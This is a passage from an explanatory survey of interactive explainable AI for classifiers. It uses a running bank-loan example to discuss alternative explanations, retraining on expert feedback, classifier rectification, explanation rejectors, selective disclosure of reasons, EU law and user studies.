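Most of these methods assume that people know what they want and can express it. Few loan officers could assign a weight to every feature before seeing an explanation. Even if they could, a bank couldn't set the weights once for everyone because, as Bounia and colleagues point out, two experts in the same field may have different preferences.

A tool could instead infer the weights from people's choices. Suppose the officer rejects "income and no defaults" and accepts "no defaults, employment and savings". If each feature $i$ has a cost $c_i$ and the officer prefers the lower total, then

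$$c_{\text{income}} + c_{\text{no defaults}} > c_{\text{no defaults}} + c_{\text{employment}} + c_{\text{savings}}$$

The penalty weight for "no defaults" cancels, so for this officer the weight for income must be greater than those for employment and savings combined. The tool can use this to choose the first explanation for the next applicant, and each new choice by the officer narrows the possible weights. In the 2025 work on logic puzzles, the program similarly learns which kinds of explanation people find easier to follow by having them compare pairs.

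One choice is weak evidence of a preference, though. The officer may have avoided income only because this applicant's accounts were hard to read, and might not avoid it for the next applicant. The tool also shouldn't rely on learned preferences to follow rules. If bank policy forbids staff to cite length of employment, the tool should exclude it every time instead of giving it a large penalty that a convenient explanation could outweigh. A tool that learns which explanations an officer accepts could also become better at winning agreement without helping the officer judge the loan. When officers can say what is wrong with an explanation, asking them is simpler and avoids these problems.

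An experiment could test whether fitting the explanation to the objection helps people decide. Researchers could give loan officers a set of applications, including some that the classifier gets wrong, and show everyone the same first explanation for each. Officers who rejected it would give their reason and then receive one of three explanations, chosen at random: the next in the solver's order, one that answers their objection, or the one that differs most from the first. All the explanations would come with proofs, so only the method of choosing would vary. The experiment should also include objections that no explanation can answer, to test what officers do when they learn this.

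The researchers should mainly measure how often the officers' final decisions are correct, but also how long the officers take and whether they can predict what the classifier would do with slightly different applicants. If showing explanations in the solver's order works as well as fitting them to the objection, any proven alternative is good enough. If showing the most different explanation works equally well, tools could do that without asking officers why they objected. If fitted explanations make officers more likely to approve the classifier's mistakes, a tool that answers every objection would do harm.

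## When another explanation is the wrong response

Suppose the loan officer believes that only people with a high income should get this loan. The tool gives "no defaults, employment and savings" as the reason for an approval, and the officer rejects it. The tool then gives "income and no defaults", and the officer signs the file. A week later, the classifier approves someone with a clean record, long employment and savings but a low income. The first explanation had already shown that the classifier would do this, but the officer accepted the second one before anyone investigated the problem.

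An abductive explanation is also a rule about everyone who shares the listed facts. If a solver has proved the explanation correct, the classifier still follows that rule after the officer sees a different one. A rejection can therefore be evidence of a fault in the model, which a tool can hide by offering alternatives until the officer accepts one.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model for prioritizing pneumonia patients. It treated asthma as a sign of lower risk because patients with asthma had received better care and so had better outcomes in the data. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for low priority would be right to object. A second explanation that left out asthma could be true and still make the model look safer than it was.

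Many rejections have nothing to do with the model. An officer may reject a reason because it is too long, or because they can't reach the employer, without disagreeing with the rule. One way to check whether they disagree with the rule is to ask if they would object to the classifier approving another applicant on the listed facts alone. The tool can illustrate this by showing the weakest applicant the rule covers, here someone with a low income and exactly 5 points.

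The officer may also be wrong. *Talking Back* (2025) describes Frank, a system that learns from a user's examples and challenges the user when a new example seems to contradict an earlier one. The user can then withdraw, relabel or revise either example. A bank's tool could show the officer a low-income applicant they approved last year and ask how the two applicants differ.

Sometimes the fault is in the data, and another explanation would not correct it. *RuleExplorer* (2024) presents a tool for inspecting the rules inside models made of many trees. An expert using it on credit data doubted a rule for approving loans. The cases behind the rule had no job, no income, no credit score and earlier defaults, yet they were labelled "approved". Most other cases like these were labelled "rejected". The expert changed the inconsistent labels and retrained the model, which raised its accuracy from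 83.60% to 86.20%. Checking other unusual rules revealed one more labelling error and 15 spurious associations, and retraining again raised accuracy to 88.60%. This is a single case study, and the expert assumed that the majority of the labels reflected the right policy.

### Training the model to avoid a reason

Ross and colleagues let an expert mark features that should not matter and then penalise the model for depending on them. Their method minimises

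$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_{i}\theta_i^2$$

Here $n$ runs over the training examples, $d$ over the features and $k$ over the classes. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the model's probability for class $k$. The last term keeps the model's parameters $\theta_i$ small. In the middle term, which is new, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert says that feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in that feature.

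In a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability $p$ of approval, the middle term for one marked feature with weight $w$ is $\lambda_1 w^2(1-2p)^2$. Training can reduce it by shrinking the weight or by moving $p$ towards 1/2. Since the first term penalises probabilities near 1/2, shrinking the weight is usually the better option. The method needs a model with derivatives, such as a neural network, so it doesn't work on an ordinary decision tree.

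The main test used pictures of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test. When Ross and colleagues penalised the network for using the squares, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same level it reaches on pictures without squares.

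Marking features takes work, though perhaps not much. On a set of small coloured images, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one rule to another. Fifty marked examples were enough if every batch of training data included some of them.

The same paper has a procedure called "find-another-explanation" for when no expert is available. It trains a network, records the features with the largest derivatives for each example, then trains a new network with a penalty for relying on those features. The coloured images followed two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. The first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, because there was no other rule to learn.

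Each explanation from this procedure belongs to a different network, so the procedure doesn't enumerate the explanations of a single model. An officer can't cite the second network's reason for a decision that the first network made. The procedure is more useful before a bank puts a model into service, when experts can compare several accurate networks and choose the one with the most sensible reasons. It also doesn't prove that no other explanation is left. Ross and colleagues stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change, and on the digits some of the later networks went back to using the grey squares.

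### Turning corrections into training data

CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting introduced in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, works with any classifier. In each round, it chooses an informative case and shows the user a prediction and an explanation, which LIME produces in their version. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right class. If the prediction is right but the explanation isn't, the user marks the features that should not have counted. CAIPI then copies the case, changes those features in the copies but keeps the class the same, adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

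Teso and Kersting tested the copies on pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners. Without corrections, a neural network's test accuracy was 48%. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised it to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above the 85% achieved with the derivative penalty.

In these tests, a program played the user and marked every irrelevant feature correctly, but real users make mistakes and miss things. The kind of model also matters. The corrections had little effect on one standard classifier, which could represent the intended rule but was not constrained enough to rely on it alone. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) cites Teso's own concern that the explainer may be unfaithful to the model, so a user could spend time correcting a reason the model never used. A proven explanation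 would avoid this, and CAIPI can work with other explainers.

In the loan example, such a correction can have an unintended effect. Suppose the officer agrees with an approval but marks employment as irrelevant. CAIPI copies the application, changes "long employment" to "short employment" and keeps the label "approve". For the applicant in the main example, the copy has 6 points and the classifier already approves it, so the new case reveals no error. For someone with only a high income and long employment, the copy has 3 points, and retraining pushes the classifier towards approving people on income alone. This makes sense if the approval was right and employment really is irrelevant. But an officer who meant only that bank policy forbids citing employment would have loosened the lending criteria by accident.

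Some models explain a prediction by showing similar examples, called prototypes. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (2021) lets users remove, add or replace prototypes. It warns that most of these interactions require users to be quite certain of their feedback, and that the more demanding ones require experts.

### Writing the objection into the classifier

Retraining comes with no guarantee. Even if the corrected case is in the new training data, a newly trained model may still get it wrong. Rectification instead edits the classifier directly so that it obeys the expert's rule. Coste-Marquis and Marquis introduced it in *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings* (2021) and worked out the two-class case in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers* (2023). If $\kappa$ is the old classifier, the new one is

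$$\kappa'(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if the expert's rules require approval of } \mathbf{x} \\ \text{refuse} & \text{if the expert's rules require refusal of } \mathbf{x} \\ \kappa(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if the rules don't cover } \mathbf{x} \text{ or contradict each other} \end{cases}$$

Coste-Marquis and Marquis start from conditions that any such edit should meet. For example, the edited classifier should follow the rules wherever they are consistent, and every other decision should stay the same. They prove that with two classes, only this edit meets all the conditions. If the classifier and the rules are both logical circuits, the edit takes time proportional to their combined size. For decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, it takes polynomial time if the rules are also written as a tree.

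In the loan example, the officer's rule is "refuse anyone without a high income". Eight of the sixteen possible applicants lack a high income, and the classifier already refuses seven of them. The edit therefore changes only the decision for the eighth, who has no defaults, long employment and savings and is now refused. The original applicant still gets the loan, and "income and no defaults" and "income and employment" still explain why. But the reason the officer rejected, "no defaults, employment and savings", is no longer sufficient for approval.

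An example from Coste-Marquis and Marquis shows a drawback of leaving all other decisions alone. A model refuses a loan to Bob, who has a low income but has repaid an earlier loan and has no debts. Alice, an experienced bank employee, disagrees and supplies two rules. The bank can lend to people with low incomes and no debts, and it should refuse anyone who hasn't repaid an earlier loan.

| Income | Repaid an earlier loan | Debts | Old decision | Alice's rules | New decision |
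|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | no | no | approve | refuse | refuse |
| high | no | yes | approve | refuse | refuse |
| high | yes | no | refuse | not covered | refuse |
| high | yes | yes | refuse | not covered | refuse |
| low | no | no | refuse | contradictory | refuse |
| low | no | yes | approve | refuse | refuse |
| low (Bob) | yes | no | refuse | approve | approve |
| low | yes | yes | approve | not covered | approve |

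Bob now gets his loan. But the new classifier refuses every customer with a high income, including those who have repaid a loan and have no debts. Alice's rules don't cover these customers, so the edit repairs one bad reason but preserves the old model's strange treatment of them.

A user can turn a rejected explanation into a rule that corrects the model. In *Rectification for Decision Trees*, a software guide from CRIL, the French laboratory where Coste-Marquis and Marquis work, a decision tree wrongly predicts that a defendant won't reoffend. The explanation is that the person has no prior offences, has a "score factor" of 0 and isn't under 25. The guide assumes the user knows that the opposite prediction is right for everyone who fits this description. One command corrects the tree, which grows from 1,079 nodes to 3,559 and then shrinks to 619 after simplification.

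This is quick, but it requires the user to know a lot. If a user knew only that the tree was wrong about one person, the same command would still label everyone with those three facts a future reoffender. Those facts were enough to produce the tree's mistaken prediction, but the opposite prediction may be wrong for other people who share them.

Rectification assumes that the expert is more reliable than the classifier. Coste-Marquis and Marquis consider this reasonable in many situations, but they leave for future work how to handle faulty or conflicting expert knowledge and how rectification compares with retraining in improving accuracy. Rectification also needs a logical description of the whole classifier, whereas the approach in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024) needs only partial and approximate knowledge of how the classifier behaves.

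### Withholding the prediction

If a bank can't repair its model while an applicant waits, it can pass badly explained cases to a person, as Stradiotti and colleagues recommend. Their method, REX, adds a second model, called a rejector, that scores the quality of each explanation before anyone sees it. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the user gets neither the prediction nor the explanation.

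The rejector learns from explanations that people have labelled as good or bad. It uses the scores from a feature attribution, along with automatic measures of faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness tests whether the features with high scores drive the prediction, and stability reflects how far explanations for the same prediction can differ.

Stradiotti and colleagues collected labels using a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal. Participants saw the players' positions, the model's estimate and SHAP scores for features such as the distance to goal. They rated their agreement with the explanation from 1 to 5 and could mark features they thought the model had misused. The researchers recruited 175 people and kept 149 after quality checks. Each of the 1,050 explanations had five ratings, and those with an average below 3 counted as low quality.

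Given a good and a bad explanation picked at random, REX ranks the good one higher about 64% of the time, for a score of 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5. The best alternative scored 0.53, and the model's confidence in its prediction scored 0.46. REX was far from reliable, even though the researchers had already removed explanations on which the raters disagreed. It did better on five other datasets with partly simulated labels, where it scored between 0.67 and 0.99.

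A rejector of this kind could have helped with the pneumonia model. Doctors would have marked as bad any explanation that cited asthma, and the rejector would have sent later patients with asthma to a doctor. But the football ratings measure whether people agree with a reason. A rejector that learns from such ratings may also withhold correct but surprising reasons and let through bad reasons that fit a common prejudice. The study didn't test whether people made better decisions with REX.

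Withholding a prediction still differs from offering another explanation, because the user doesn't see the prediction and someone has to decide the case without it. The threshold determines how many such cases there are, and a bank with few staff would be tempted to set it low.

### When the bank chooses which reason to give

In all these methods, the person who objects and the people who run the model want the same thing, which Bordt and colleagues call a cooperative context. A bank that has refused a customer is in an adversarial context, because it may want to give a reason that the customer can't contest. It could have many to choose from, since Bordt and colleagues found over 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data. Which counterfactuals work also depends on the model. For a typical person, fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted-tree model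 also worked for logistic regression.

Formal enumeration prevents the bank from giving a false reason, as long as someone can check the proof, but the bank can still choose a convenient one. For example, an applicant with savings but a low income, past defaults and short employment has only 1 point. Any two of these three problems are enough for a refusal, because an applicant with both can reach at most 4 points. There are therefore three abductive explanations: "low income and past defaults", "low income and short employment", and "past defaults and short employment".

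Suppose the bank would rather not mention employment, because the rule counts against people who took time off to raise children. It can send a letter that gives "low income and past defaults" as the reasons, with a full proof. Everything in the letter is true, but the customer may wrongly conclude that employment played no part.

An obvious reply is to make the bank disclose more. The table shows what this applicant would learn from several kinds of disclosure.

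| The bank discloses | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| one explanation of its choice | low income and past defaults guarantee refusal |
| the number of explanations | there are two others |
| the features common to all explanations | there are none |
| the features in at least one explanation | income, defaults and employment all count |
| the full list | which pairs guarantee refusal |

An applicant who is told the number of explanations at least learns that the bank had a choice. The features common to all the explanations are easy to compute, with one sufficiency test per feature, and would include any feature that the decision couldn't do without. Here the applicant learns nothing from them, because each explanation leaves out a different fact. The features in at least one explanation are more informative, but finding them can be much harder, as with the request for a reason that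 involves savings. The full list is best when it is short. Nobody could read 352,716 explanations, although a consumer group could search the file for a particular feature.

A list of explanations can be complete only for one model and one set of possible inputs. A bank that chooses the sample of past cases, or the rules for which applicants are possible, influences which explanations appear on the list. The customer can't check that the list is complete without access to the model.

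Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank's explanations are redundant, because an outside examiner must be able to query the model to check them, and can then test the model directly. They advise the examiner to ignore the explanations and measure, for example, how the bank's decisions differ between groups, using data that the examiner chooses.

Formal methods can be part of such an examination if the examiner runs them and has full access to the model. To check whether gender affects decisions, the examiner can have a solver search for two applicants who differ only in gender and get different decisions. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, gender appears in no abductive explanation of any decision, because removing it from a sufficient set would leave the set sufficient. This one proof covers every customer, so the examiner does not need to enumerate anyone's explanations. But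 it does not cover features that stand in for gender, such as length of employment in the example above, so the examiner still needs to compare the outcomes of different groups.

### Does the law require a second explanation?

The European Union provisions that Bordt and colleagues reviewed in 2022 don't mention a second explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that make certain automated decisions about people must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". A recital, which is part of the law's introduction and not binding in the same way, mentions a right to obtain "an explanation". Scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation.

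When a fully automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on people, the GDPR lets them ask for a person to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. An applicant who rejects the bank's reason can therefore ask for a review, which may be more useful than another reason. These rights belong to the applicant, not the loan officer, and may not apply when an officer makes the final decision.

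Bordt and colleagues read the draft EU AI Act as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but not as creating a general duty to explain. Their reading can't settle what the final text requires.

### What experiments with people have tested

Of the experiments with people, Shitole and colleagues' comparison of graphs and heatmaps comes closest to testing several explanations against one. But the students only had to predict the classifier's behaviour, not decide whether to rely on it.

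Teso and Kersting studied trust by showing 17 students three sessions in which a program learned to classify small black-and-white images. The predictions were the same in each session, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The first session had no explanations. In the second, the explanations eventually matched the correct rule, and in the third they never did.

| Students who believed that the program had learned | No explanations | Explanations that became correct | Explanations that stayed wrong |
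|---|---|---|---|
| to classify images correctly | 11 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| the correct rule | 6 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 2 of 17 |

The sample was small, and each student saw all three sessions, so earlier sessions may have affected later answers. Still, the students seem to have treated bad reasons as evidence against the program, even when its latest predictions were right. The table also suggests how a bank could gain trust it hasn't earned. More than twice as many students believed that the program worked when its explanations looked better, though its predictions were exactly the same.

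*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants could explore an explanation themselves. In a text task, for example, they could move a slider to highlight more or fewer of the words behind a prediction. This resembles reading further down a list of scores, since the extra words come from the same explanation.

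None of these designs has people reject one proven explanation and then receive another, so they can't show whether the second explanation would help an officer reach the right decision or only make the officer more willing to sign.
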